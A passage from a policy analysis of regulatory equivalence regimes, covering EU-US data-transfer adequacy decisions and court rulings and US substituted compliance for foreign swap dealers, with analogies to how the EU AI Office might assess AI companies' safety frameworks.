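| Dispute service exists, and claimed memberships of privacy schemes are genuine | 505 |
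| Public can read the policy without a password or a special request | 354 |
| No unauthorised seals or false claims of official certification | 348 |

Fewer than a third of current members passed. Only 54 of the 348 extended their promise to all categories of data, while others limited it, for example to staff records.

Some of these tests involved judgement. Safe Harbor's official guidance required complaint procedures to be affordable, but Connolly decided which ones were too expensive. One popular arbitration service charged at least $120 an hour for a minimum of four hours, plus a $950 fee, so the cheapest case cost $1,430. Few people would pay even part of that to pursue a minor privacy complaint. Without the affordability test, at most 107 more organisations would have passed, bringing the total to 455, or 41% of current members.

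The audit covered documents, so it couldn't show how carefully companies handled data. A firm with a broken link might have had excellent security. But the audit did show how little supervision there was, because officials could have found the same faults by looking online.

Another 206 organisations claimed on their websites to belong to Safe Harbor when they were not current members. More than half of these claims had been false for over a year, and the oldest dated from June 2003. Private certification schemes had vouched for 36 of the 206.

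The European Commission already knew that Safe Harbor had problems. Its 2002 review found that a substantial number of companies weren't open enough about their commitments. In 2004 it examined a tenth of the members and found that fewer than half had published policies reflecting all seven principles. Even so, an official at the US Department of Commerce said in 2007 that the EU regarded Safe Harbor as a "gold standard".

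### Enforcement before and after 2009

In 2008, Connolly found no indication that American authorities had acted against any of the false membership claims. The FTC brought six cases in 2009, partly in response to the audit. Connolly complained in *EU/US Safe Harbor* (2013), submitted as evidence to the European Parliament, that the six companies were small and that the FTC had imposed no actual sanctions on them. The FTC also included Safe Harbor concerns in cases against Google and Facebook in 2011 and MySpace in 2012.

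One of the six, Directors Desk, had not told its customers who would resolve their disputes. It used an arbitration service that charged $4,000 to file a privacy complaint. The FTC pursued the company for falsely claiming membership but took no action over the missing information.

False claims of membership rose from just over 200 in 2008 to 331 in 2010 and 427 in September 2013, but genuine membership also more than doubled. About one public claim in six was false in 2008 (206 out of 1,315), and Connolly put the figure at one in seven in 2013. Enforcement therefore seems to have done little to deter false claims. Publishing a policy became more common, and by 2013 over 90% of members had a public one, but more than 30% still failed to give details of their dispute service.

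### Schrems I: what "adequate" means

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, then asked the Irish data protection commissioner to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The commissioner refused to investigate, partly because the European Commission had already found American data protection adequate. Schrems challenged the refusal in court, and the Irish judges referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

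The reasoning in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), usually called Schrems I, runs as follows:

1. The directive allows a finding of adequacy only if a country "ensures" adequate protection. Its purpose is to maintain the EU's high level of protection after data leave the EU.
2. The country's protection doesn't have to be identical to the EU's, but it must be "essentially equivalent". Otherwise companies could escape EU law by processing data abroad.
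3. The country may use different means, but these must prove effective in practice. The Commission therefore has to examine how the country applies its rules as well as what the rules say.
4. Protection can change. The Commission must check periodically whether its finding is still justified, and must also check whenever evidence casts doubt on it.
5. Privacy is a fundamental right and a wrong finding affects a great many people, so the Commission has limited discretion and judges must review its findings strictly.

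The second step is the most open to dispute because the legislature had written "adequate", and in ordinary English something can be adequate without being as good as the alternative. The Court relied instead on the law's purpose, reasoning that companies could easily avoid the rules at home if they could move their servers abroad and give their customers less protection.

The third step makes this an outcome test, but it does not require proof of injury. The Court said that a person's privacy rights can be interfered with even if the person has suffered no adverse consequences. An AI regulator could similarly find a safeguard inadequate before anyone had used the model to cause a disaster.

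The Court accepted Safe Harbor's use of self-certification in principle, but held that its reliability depended on effective ways of detecting and punishing violations. The Safe Harbor principles bound only the companies that joined, not the American government, and companies had to disregard them when they conflicted with national security requirements. The Commission's decision contained no finding that American rules limited the resulting interference with Europeans' rights, or that Europeans had an effective legal remedy against it. The FTC could not provide one, because its powers covered only commercial disputes.

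On 6 October 2015 the Court declared the Safe Harbor decision invalid because the Commission had never stated that the United States in fact ensured adequate protection through its laws or international commitments, and had not properly examined the state's own powers. The Court said it did not need to examine the content of the Safe Harbor principles, so the scheme's serious failure to supervise companies, including the false claims and broken links Connolly found, did not decide the case.

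The judgment also makes the AI Act's wording harder to interpret. The Act requires companies outside the Code to show "adequate" means of compliance and uses "equivalent" elsewhere. The Commission could argue that the Court has already read "adequate" as "essentially equivalent", and that companies should not be able to avoid the Act's protection by declining to sign the Code. But the Court compared American protection with binding EU law, which for an AI company would be Article 55, so Schrems I does not show that a framework must match a voluntary code. It does support checking, and later rechecking, whether the company's measures work in practice.

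### Schrems II: a remedy without power

The Commission adopted a replacement, the EU-US Privacy Shield, on 12 July 2016. Companies could use it from 1 August, according to *Reality and Illusion in EU Data Transfer Regulation Post Schrems*, an academic critique of the EU's transfer rules. This time the Commission examined American surveillance law, and it found the protection essentially equivalent to the EU's.

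In Schrems II, decided on 16 July 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2020) disagreed on two grounds. One was that American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a special court approved whole surveillance programmes rather than individual foreign targets. Other surveillance took place under a presidential order. The Court found that neither Section 702 nor the order set sufficiently clear limits.

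The other ground was that Europeans had no effective remedy. The United States had created an ombudsperson to handle their complaints, but this was a State Department official who reported to the Secretary of State. The Court found no sufficient guarantee of the ombudsperson's independence and no indication that the ombudsperson could make decisions binding on the intelligence services.

The ombudsperson could have passed a rule-by-rule test as the American counterpart of the EU's right to a judicial remedy. Assessors should be just as cautious about an AI company's internal safety committee, because if the chief executive can overrule it without explanation, having one is weak evidence that the company will delay a dangerous release.

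### The 2023 framework and the Latombe judgment

In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which required American signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate. It also provided for a Data Protection Review Court, which is part of the Justice Department rather than the judiciary but has power to bind the intelligence agencies. On 10 July 2023 the Commission adopted its third finding, for companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Companies still certify themselves, and more than 3,700 were taking part in November 2026.

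Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the finding. He acted in a personal capacity, although he also sat on the board of the French data protection authority (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). He argued that the new review body wasn't independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation.

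The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It accepted that enough safeguards protected the review body's independence, including a rule that the attorney general could dismiss its judges only for cause. It also held that EU law did not necessarily require advance approval for bulk collection, and that later review by this body was sufficient.

The judges assessed American data protection as it stood when the Commission adopted the decision in July 2023. They added that the Commission could suspend, amend or repeal its finding if American law changed. Latombe therefore lost his challenge to the original finding, but the ruling did not establish that protection was still adequate in 2025.

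Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025 (case C-703/25 P), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal of challenge*. The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026. Such appeals deal only with points of law, so the Court could decide it without examining everything that has changed in Washington since 2023.

### Changes in Washington since 2023

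The Commission's finding relied partly on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American body that can examine classified surveillance programmes. Under the executive order, the board also reviews how the new safeguards and complaints procedure work. It normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican.

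That May, a federal judge ruled that the removal of two of them was illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The government appealed, and the appeals court put the case on hold while the Supreme Court considered the president's power to dismiss members of the FTC (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). On 13 November 2026, James was still urging judges to side with the dismissed members (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026). Four days later, Birle reported that an appeals panel was considering removals from two little-known boards, probably including this one (*DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, 2026).

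The oversight board still publishes its staff's work under rules it adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. In an April 2026 report, the staff largely praised Section 702 and warned that too few searches for Americans' information might let threats go unnoticed. Critics quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) said the board was meant to have independence and several members, and now had neither. The staff may well have been right about the programme's value, but a European regulator has less reason to trust their conclusion when no board members with other views could question it.

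PCLOB's news page, *Events and Press*, records that Williams met Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for data protection, on 20 July 2026 to discuss the board's continuing role in the framework. A gap analysis that listed only institutions would show no change, since the board still exists, publishes reports and meets foreign officials.

A second change concerns the FTC. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. A month later, the EU's data protection authorities wrote to McGrath through the European Data Protection Board (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). They pointed out that the European Commission's 2023 decision had expressly referred to the commissioners' protection from dismissal, and asked the Commission to assess whether the decision was affected.

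Schrems's campaign group, noyb, went further in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), calling for an orderly withdrawal of the finding. It counted 259 references to the FTC in the decision. The count shows how prominent the agency is, but not how much protection depends on its independence. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal scholarship site, published a more precise argument that even if the FTC can still refuse direct presidential orders, the threat of dismissal rules out oversight comparable to the European standard.

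IAPP's *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* (2026) argues that the ruling may not affect the Data Protection Review Court in the same way. Congress had protected the FTC's commissioners by statute, whereas the review court's protection comes from the executive branch. This leaves less for the ruling to strike down, but it also lets a president remove the protection without Congress's approval.

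American law has also moved in the other direction. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Existing authorisations continue until they expire, and lawmakers said the surveillance court approved a one-year authorisation in March. Once these expire, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target unless Congress renews the law. This could end much of the surveillance that troubled the Court in Schrems II, but two senators have already suggested drafting an executive order to fill the gap.

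Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, called the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. Events the following year supported this assessment, as the protection around the framework's principles changed even though the principles themselves were not rewritten.

### Politics, litigation and the Commission's reply

Critics say that the Commission decides adequacy for political reasons and that only litigation corrects its mistakes. The best evidence for this is the Commission's own response to Snowden's disclosures. In November 2013 it reported that Safe Harbor had become a channel through which American intelligence agencies obtained Europeans' data, and concluded that the current arrangement "cannot be maintained". But it said that revoking Safe Harbor would harm member companies in the EU and the United States, and it chose to negotiate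 instead. Safe Harbor was still in force when the Court ruled almost two years later.

Harm to companies matters, and many of those companies were European or had European customers. But the legal test was whether people's data had adequate protection, which doesn't depend on how much a business relies on the transfers. That reliance could justify a transition period or a quick renegotiation. The Commission's role is also awkward, because it negotiates the arrangement with Washington and then judges whether the result is good enough.

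Negotiation has still won Europeans stronger remedies against American intelligence agencies. Safe Harbor offered no remedy, Privacy Shield gave them an ombudsperson, and the present framework gives them a review body that can issue binding decisions. Each improvement followed a scandal or a defeat in court, which suggests that the Commission bargains better when it would otherwise lose the arrangement.

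The Commission replied to current critics at a privacy conference in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Louisa Klingvall, the official in charge of data flows, said the effect of the FTC ruling was under "ongoing assessment". She said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than government access, and did not affect other legal tools for transferring data. She described legal challenges as part of a healthy system and said the Commission would continue to defend the framework.

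Klingvall is right to separate government access from the supervision of companies. The Court struck down both earlier findings because of government access to data, so it has never decided how independent the American regulator of companies must be. But Article 45 treats independent supervision as a separate factor, and a failure there could be enough to make protection inadequate.

Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, told the same audience that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. He added that a complaint reaches the FTC only after the company, an independent complaints body and binding arbitration have failed to resolve it. This offers limited reassurance, because people can complain only about violations they know of. Under Safe Harbor, hundreds of companies falsely claimed membership for years, and it took an outside consultancy to count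 them. Repeating Connolly's audit on today's 3,700 participants would cost little and show whether supervision has improved.

The criticism about litigation is correct for the United States so far. The Commission has never withdrawn an American adequacy decision, though it has withdrawn equivalence findings in finance. National data protection authorities must examine complaints, but under Schrems I they cannot contradict the Commission's finding while it remains in force, and only the Court of Justice can declare it invalid.

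### How long the flawed findings lasted

| Finding | Commission's decision | End | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 26 July 2000 | 6 October 2015, struck down | 15 years and 2 months |
| Privacy Shield | 12 July 2016 | 16 July 2020, struck down | 4 years |
| Data Privacy Framework | 10 July 2023 | Still in force in early December 2026 | Nearly 3 years and 5 months |

No court has found the third decision flawed. But for all except nine months between July 2000 and July 2020, European companies sent data to the United States under a decision that the Court later declared invalid.

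Safe Harbor lasted so long partly because American surveillance was secret. Its main legal defect existed from the start, because the Commission had never made the necessary finding about American law. But Congress enacted Section 702 only in 2008, and the public learned the scale of the surveillance in 2013. Schrems complained within weeks of Snowden's first disclosures, and the Court ruled two years and three months later.

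The Commission had enough evidence of failures in supervision to demand better enforcement of Safe Harbor long before it knew about mass surveillance. The scheme remained in force for more than thirteen years after the Commission's first critical review and almost seven years after Connolly's audit.

The Court struck down Privacy Shield sooner largely because Schrems's renewed complaint against Facebook was already moving through the Irish system when the Commission adopted the framework. In August 2026, Schrems's lawyers were drafting another challenge based on the FTC ruling, but they had not filed it by mid-November. If that case takes as long as Schrems I did from complaint to judgment, the Court will not rule before 2029.

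A court cannot retrieve data that American agencies have already copied. The AI Office would face a similar problem if it accepted a weak framework from a company that publishes its models' weights, because it could not recall every copy that people had downloaded.

Schrems and Latombe could challenge a published decision that set out the Commission's reasons. If the AI Office accepted a company's framework, a citizen who objected might have no formal act to challenge in court.

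## Derivatives: substituted compliance between regulators

When the European Commission finds another country's data protection adequate, it leaves that country's authorities to enforce the rules. American financial regulators keep more control over foreign banks that trade derivatives. Under what they call substituted compliance, a bank may follow its home country's rules in place of some American ones, but it stays registered in the United States, where the regulator can inspect its records and punish it.

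### Swaps, clearing houses and margin

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Swaps are derivatives in which two parties exchange payments. In an interest rate swap, one party pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. A company with a variable-rate loan can use one to make its costs predictable. In a credit default swap, which works like insurance, one party pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a borrower defaults.

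Swaps can run for years, and either party may go bankrupt in the meantime. A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so if one party fails, the other still gets paid. To protect itself, the clearing house collects collateral called initial margin from its members, which are mostly large banks. The margin should cover what the clearing house could lose while it closes a failed member's positions.

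Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks mostly arranged swaps with each other by telephone or electronic message. Schwartz (2013), in *The CFTC's Cross-Border Guidance for Swaps and Substituted Compliance Regime*, explains that because banks had no duty to report or clear these trades, only the two parties knew of them. The American insurer AIG nearly collapsed in 2008 because of trades made by its London office, and the government bailout cost $182 billion, according to Levinson (2015), in *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*. In 2009, leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed on reforms, and in 2010 the US Congress passed its own, the Dodd-Frank Act.

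Congress extended the new rules to activities abroad that have a "direct and significant" connection with American commerce. Suppose a German bank registered as a swap dealer in the United States sells a swap to an American pension fund. Both EU and American law cover the trade, so the bank may have to keep two sets of records and send two sets of reports. If German secrecy laws forbid the bank to show its records to foreign officials, it may be unable to obey both those laws and the American rules.

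The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees most swaps. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees those based on particular securities, such as one company's shares or bonds. These security-based swaps make up about 5% of swaps trading, according to IATP, an American research and advocacy group.

### How the CFTC compared European rules with its own

The CFTC's *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance With Certain Swap Regulations* (2013) described how the agency would judge foreign rules. They had to be comparable to the American rules and as comprehensive, but did not need to be identical. The agency would also consider how well the foreign authority supervised firms and whether it had the power to enforce its rules.

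On 20 December 2013, the CFTC approved its first comparability findings, for Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. *Comparability Determination for the European Union* (2013) covers how dealers manage themselves. It describes the CFTC's approach as "outcome-based", but compares EU and US rules one requirement at a time.

| Subject | American requirement | European requirement | What a European dealer still had to do |
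|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery after a disruption | Resume operations, generally within the next business day | Resume services in a "timely" way | Nothing more |
| Limits on the size of positions | Written procedures with an early warning system | General duty to monitor compliance with the law | Obey the limits themselves |
| Risk controls at members of clearing houses | Stress tests at least once a week, among other checks | General duties to assess and manage risk | Nothing more |
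| Risk reports | Quarterly, to management and the CFTC | At least once a year, to senior management | Produce quarterly reports and send them to the CFTC |
| Compliance report | Annual, certified and sent to the CFTC | At least once a year, to senior management | Certify the European report and send it to the CFTC |
| Records | Open to American authorities | Available to the home supervisor | Open them to American authorities |

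In every category it assessed, the CFTC found at least some of the European standards "generally identical in intent" to its own. The agency compared the rules' purposes and assumed that rules with the same purpose would have similar effects, though they may not. Its determination contains no figures on how quickly European dealers had recovered from past disruptions or how often they had exceeded their own risk limits.

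The CFTC's most generous finding is on stress tests. It acknowledged that the European standards were less specific than its own, but relied on a statement by the applicants (the European Commission and ESMA, the EU's markets regulator) that the general duties would require the same weekly tests. FSIS sends auditors to watch foreign meat inspectors at work, whereas the CFTC generally relied on the applicant's description of its own law. If that description was wrong, the finding might not be valid, and a dealer could lose its protection because of the applicant's mistake.

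The CFTC was much stricter where Europe had no rule yet. In a separate notice on the rules for individual trades, also titled *Comparability Determination for the European Union* (2013), it declined to assess mandatory clearing or the immediate public reporting of trades because there was no EU law to compare. It had observed that dealers had been clearing interest rate and credit default swaps voluntarily for many years, but it used this only to argue that they needed no more time before the American requirement applied. An official applying a pure outcome test would have asked how many European trades already went through clearing houses.

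The CFTC also allowed a dealer to follow a foreign rule in place of an American one only if the foreign rule legally bound the dealer. By this standard, most company safety frameworks would not qualify for comparison with the Code, because no authority can enforce them. A developer covered by California's law could reply that the state requires it to follow its published framework. That would answer the objection about enforcement, but it would not show that the framework is strong enough.

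Commissioner Scott O'Malia voted against the findings because he thought the method too rigid. He had already opposed the guidance in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner Scott D. O'Malia* (2013). In his dissent from the December findings, he accused the CFTC of a "narrow rule-by-rule approach". Regulators from the main markets had agreed earlier that year to compare broad categories of rules, but for Japan the CFTC accepted seven provisions on trading documents and left out two others. He also complained that commissioners had received the foreign regulators' comments only a few days before the vote, and that the CFTC had not yet signed agreements with those regulators to supervise dealers jointly.

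O'Malia was right about the method. The three commissioners in the majority described it in much the same way, though more favorably, saying they had reviewed each foreign provision and compared its intended outcome with the CFTC's objectives. But he exaggerated when he suggested that the agency had picked out foreign rules identical to its own, since it accepted "timely" recovery in place of a one-day target. He wanted to extend the temporary exemption for foreign dealers while their governments finished writing rules. That would have allowed a better comparison, but it would also have prolonged the dealers' conditional relief from the American rules.

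### How an outcome test becomes a list of conditions

The CFTC could not observe the outcome it cared about most. It wanted dealers to manage their risks well enough not to fail, but large dealers rarely fail, so a few quiet years prove little. It therefore named four "critical elements" of a risk management programme:

- the dealer identifies its categories of risk;
- senior management and the board approve a limit for each;
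- an independent unit runs the programme;
- management and the board review the risks periodically.

Officials then looked for each element in European law. If an element they considered necessary was missing, such as quarterly risk reports, they let the dealer use European rules on condition that it supplied that element. The test started from an outcome but became a shorter rule-by-rule comparison. This is still better than requiring dealers to follow every American rule, because a dealer can organise its compliance department in the European way and add a few reports.

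Some conditions are unavoidable, however good the foreign system is. The American rule on records is meant to let American officials see a dealer's business, and showing the records to a supervisor in Frankfurt does not achieve that. Similarly, the Code's incident reports are meant to inform the AI Office. A company might investigate incidents very well and tell its own board within an hour, but the Office would still not know about them. The Office could ask a company outside the Code to add such reports, though the AI Act provides no formal decision that could carry this condition.

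In its *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance in Connection with Certain Requirements* (2021), which covers British dealers, the SEC promises a "holistic approach" focused on outcomes "rather than predicating substituted compliance on requirement-by-requirement similarity". It acknowledges that another country may reach the same outcome with more or fewer specific rules. The SEC also considers how effectively the foreign authority supervises firms. It says it would struggle to approve a system in which the authority supervised only a dealer's local business and ignored its cross-border trades.

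But the SEC attached conditions to the order wherever it thought British rules alone would not produce a comparable result. Before the British regulator could apply, it had to give "adequate assurances" that dealers could open their books to American inspectors. The two countries' authorities also had to sign a cooperation agreement before dealers could use substituted compliance. Dealers could not substitute foreign rules for the American ones on fraud, registration or public reporting of trades.

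The advocacy group Better Markets urged the SEC to approve foreign rules only if there was evidence that they would produce "substantially similar" outcomes. The SEC replied that its assessments already reflected a close reading of British requirements, which is evidence about the law but not about the outcomes Better Markets had raised.

The SEC announced its first final order, for Germany, in December 2020. An order for France followed in July 2021 and was the first to cover capital and margin, according to Patel's *SEC Grants Substituted Compliance Determination for France*. By October, the law firm Cadwalader reports, the SEC had added an order for Spain and extended the German one to capital and margin. Amending the German order let the SEC apply what it had accepted elsewhere, but dealers had to keep up with the changing conditions.

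These orders set very specific conditions. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Specifies Financial Reporting Conditions for Non-U.S. SBSDs*, some foreign dealers must file a financial report on an American form within 35 days of the end of each month. This seems to be the kind of duplication that substituted compliance was meant to remove, but the SEC has a reasonable motive, because its staff can compare a dealer in Paris with one in New York only if both report the same figures. The AI Office has the same difficulty comparing companies' evaluations of biological risk.

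Both agencies can punish a dealer for breaking the foreign rule it follows in place of theirs. Under the SEC's orders, a British dealer that breaks the British rule it relies on, or fails to meet a condition of the order, has violated the corresponding American requirement. A commissioner made the same point about the CFTC's rules in a statement published with the agency's later findings on capital (CFTC, 2024). The SEC can therefore act against one dealer and leave the order in force for the others. The EU has repealed some of its equivalence decisions in finance and let others lapse, which affects every firm that relied on them.

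### The clearing house dispute and the margin arithmetic

European banks also use American clearing houses, and the EU had to decide whether American rules made those clearing houses safe enough. The talks lasted more than three years. Much of the difficulty was about margin for futures, which are standardised derivatives traded on an exchange.

A clearing house sets margin by estimating how far prices could move during the "liquidation period", the time it would need to close a failed member's positions. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, EU rules for futures required a liquidation period of at least two days and let a member post margin on its clients' net position, which is their bets on a price rise minus their bets on a fall. US rules required at least one day, but the member had to post margin on the gross position, counting each client separately.

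The European two-day rule can require less margin than the American one-day rule because it nets clients' positions against each other. Suppose one client of a bank holds 100 contracts that gain when the price rises, and another holds 80 that gain when it falls. Assume that covering one contract for one day requires $1,000 of margin. The American rule requires margin on 100 + 80 = 180 contracts, or $180,000. The European rule requires margin only on the net position of 100 − 80 = 20 contracts.

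Covering two days takes less than twice the margin of covering one, because a price that rises on Monday may fall on Tuesday. If each day's movement is independent and equally variable, the typical total movement grows with the square root of the number of days. The European margin is therefore 20 × $1,000 × √2, or about $28,300. The American rule requires more than six times as much, even though its liquidation period is half as long.

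| Positions held through one bank | US rule: one day, gross | EU rule: two days, net |
|---|---|---|
| Clients hold +100 and −80 | $180,000 | $28,300 |
| Clients hold +100 and −17 | $117,000 | $117,400 |
| Clients hold +100 and +80 | $180,000 | $254,600 |
| The bank itself holds +20 | $20,000 | $28,300 |

The European rule collects more only when the net position is more than about 71% (1/√2) of the gross one, which happens when nearly all of a bank's clients are betting the same way. In a crisis, one bad day often follows another, so the second day may add more risk than the square root rule in the table allows for.

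Which rule protects people better depends on what the clearing house does after a bank fails, not just on how much money the rule collects. If the clearing house closes both clients' positions together, the gains on one side pay for most of the losses on the other. It needs to cover only 20 contracts, and a second day's margin gives it useful extra time. If it wants to move each client to a different bank, it needs collateral for all 180. Regulators who disagree about what should happen after a failure will therefore disagree about which margin is adequate, even if they agree on the arithmetic.

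The settlement appears in the CFTC's *Common Approach for Transatlantic CCPs* (2016), a joint statement with the European Commission from 10 February 2016. The EU would find the American rules equivalent if the clearing houses seeking recognition confirmed that their own procedures:

- set margin for a two-day period on members' own positions in exchange-traded derivatives;
- limited the risk that margin demands would rise sharply in a crisis and make it worse;
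- kept enough resources to survive the default of the two members to which they had the greatest exposure.

The two-day condition applied only to positions that members held for themselves, as in the last row of the table, and not to client positions such as the +100 and −80. A bank's own positions offset one another under either system, so for these the American rule has no gross calculation to make up for its shorter period, and it collects about 29% less margin. The negotiators thus required two days only where the American rule was plainly weaker. ESMA was separately considering whether to let European clearing houses use a standard similar to the American one for clients.

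American agricultural contracts traded and cleared within the United States were exempt from all three conditions. The CFTC gave a risk-based reason, that these markets have few links with the rest of the financial system, and also a reason unrelated to risk, that they matter to American farmers and ranchers.

Both sides also had a deadline, because EU firms had to clear certain interest rate swaps from 21 June 2016 and many wanted to do so in the United States. Recognition would also make American clearing houses cheaper for European banks to use. The EU published its decision on 16 March. According to another Mondaq briefing, the decision covered clearing houses that American authorities considered systemically important and others that opted into similar standards.

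The EU found a country's rules equivalent partly because of promises in private firms' rulebooks. This makes the decision more similar to judging an AI company's safety framework than most decisions about foreign law are. The approach worked because the missing protection was a number that a clearing house could put in its procedures and a supervisor could check.

### How American banks removed the guarantees

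Substituted compliance matters only to firms that the American rules cover. The 2013 guidance applied many of those rules to a bank's foreign affiliate if the American parent guaranteed its swaps, since the parent would have to pay if the affiliate couldn't. Levinson reports that virtually all of these affiliates' swaps carried such a guarantee at the time. The banks noticed that the final guidance counted only "explicit" promises of support, so they asked clients to sign new contracts without a guarantee. A London affiliate could then trade with foreign clients largely outside the CFTC's rules, with no need to show that British or EU rules were comparable.

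Banks had earlier relied on a different footnote to avoid the rules, arranging trades in the United States and recording them in affiliates abroad. Treasury & Risk (2013) reported that the CFTC moved to stop this in November 2013 by advising that the rules applied whenever US-based staff arranged, negotiated or executed a deal. Removing guarantees was harder to stop because it changed the legal fact on which the guidance depended.

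By mid-2014, the five biggest American banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts, according to a derivatives lawyer whom Levinson cites. Madigan's *100% not guaranteed* describes one large bank that removed guarantees from swaps between its London affiliate and around 20 foreign dealers.

The best measurement comes from trading between dealers in euro interest rate swaps. American banks' monthly volume fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion by August 2014, a drop of nearly 90%. Levinson warns that these figures are misleading, because the banks were trading as vigorously as ever, but their London affiliates' trades now appeared in the data as those of European banks. The fall therefore reflects a change in labels and legal coverage. January 2013 also came before the guidance, so the figures cannot show how much of the change was due to the guarantees alone.

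The banks had a case for removing the guarantees. The industry's lobby group, SIFMA, argued that the change let affiliates compete "on a level playing field" with foreign rivals, in a memo described by Treasury & Risk (2014). Executives told Levinson that European trading venues were turning American banks away to avoid the CFTC's jurisdiction. SIFMA also said that removing guarantees reduced the risk passed back to the United States, which is legally true because a client of the London affiliate can no longer claim against the parent.

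It is less clear that the economic risk moved. If clients had believed the parent would let its affiliate fail, they should have demanded better prices for trading with a weaker party, but investors said prices hardly changed. Clients may have expected a rescue anyway. Some also had little choice, since JPMorgan told one hedge fund to sign or find another bank. The steady prices are therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the parents still bore the risk.

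Some protection remained, because affiliates still had to report swaps to a central database and the Federal Reserve supervised the banks' worldwide operations. The affiliates mainly escaped rules that made trading more open and competitive, such as the requirement to trade common swaps on electronic platforms. An AI company could also try to stay outside the law's scope instead of defending its own framework as a substitute. The AI Act's definition excludes research models that are not yet on the market, so a company that kept its most capable model for internal use might never have to justify its framework for that model.

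The CFTC wrote to five large banks in July 2014 to ask about the practice, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. In June 2015, it proposed margin rules that would cover affiliates without guarantees (*CFTC casts margin net to catch US banks' affiliates*). Coverage depended on whether the parent included the affiliate in its consolidated accounts, which a bank cannot change by rewording a contract. But the proposal applied only to margin on swaps that did not go through a clearing house. The trade magazine article *Double standards* pointed out that affiliates would still escape the other rules.

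### The 2020 rule and its critics

In July 2020, the CFTC replaced much of the guidance with a binding rule. *Cross-border application* (2021), the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a guarantee as a legally enforceable right to collect payment from the guarantor. The guidance had also counted other formal arrangements that supported an affiliate's ability to pay. An earlier proposal would have covered foreign affiliates based on their parents' accounts, but the final rule instead created a category called the "significant risk subsidiary". This category has high size thresholds and exempts most affiliates of supervised banks.

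Commissioner Dan Berkovitz dissented because he thought the rule too lax. His *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule* (2020) cites the agency's admission that "few, if any" firms would fall into the new category. He noted that in a recent one-year period, several American banks had booked more than 10%, and in some cases nearly 50%, of their swaps with each other through foreign subsidiaries. He also objected that the CFTC would no longer apply its rules to a trade solely because staff in the United States had negotiated it, which reversed the advice of November 2013.

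Chairman Heath Tarbert replied that the agency should concentrate on risks for which nobody else was responsible. He stressed in *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert* that swaps with an American guarantee still counted, and that the exempt subsidiaries either belonged to groups supervised by the Federal Reserve or faced comparable capital and margin rules at home. This answers the fear of another AIG reasonably well, but it is less convincing on open trading, because checking that a bank has enough capital doesn't show whether its clients can see competing prices. Berkovitz added that Congress had relied on bank supervision alone before 2008, and that this approach had failed.

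The rule also stopped requiring foreign standards to be as comprehensive as American ones. The CFTC could accept them if "some or all" were comparable or would lead to comparable outcomes, and it could consider any factors it thought appropriate. Berkovitz called this "not a standard at all" and predicted that the agency would find it very hard to refuse an application. He had voted for every finding put to him under the old test, so he was not objecting to substituted compliance itself. Commissioner Rostin Behnam similarly supported deferring to foreign regulators after sound comparisons but warned of "slippage" (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding the Cross-Border Application*, 2020).

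O'Malia had wanted the agency to judge foreign systems more broadly, and the 2020 test lets it do so. That freedom also makes a weak approval hard to challenge, because a critic cannot point to a requirement that the agency ignored. The rule does make applicants supply some of the analysis that an outcome test needs. They must match each goal of the American requirements with a foreign provision, identify any goal that has none, explain how outcomes are comparable despite the differences, and describe how the foreign authority detects and deters violations. The AI Office could ask for the same four things in a gap analysis, but instead of describing a foreign authority's enforcement, a company would need to give other evidence that it follows its own rules.

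In July 2024 the CFTC accepted capital and financial reporting rules from Japan, Mexico, the EU and the UK for dealers that American bank regulators do not supervise, and it later added certain French dealers under a newer EU regime, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Grants Substituted Compliance for French Nonbank Swap Dealers*. The CFTC has continued to attach conditions, and its EU order lists those that dealers must meet. It made these decisions under a separate rule on capital, so they do not show whether Berkovitz was right about the 2020 test.

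## When the EU withdrew equivalence in finance

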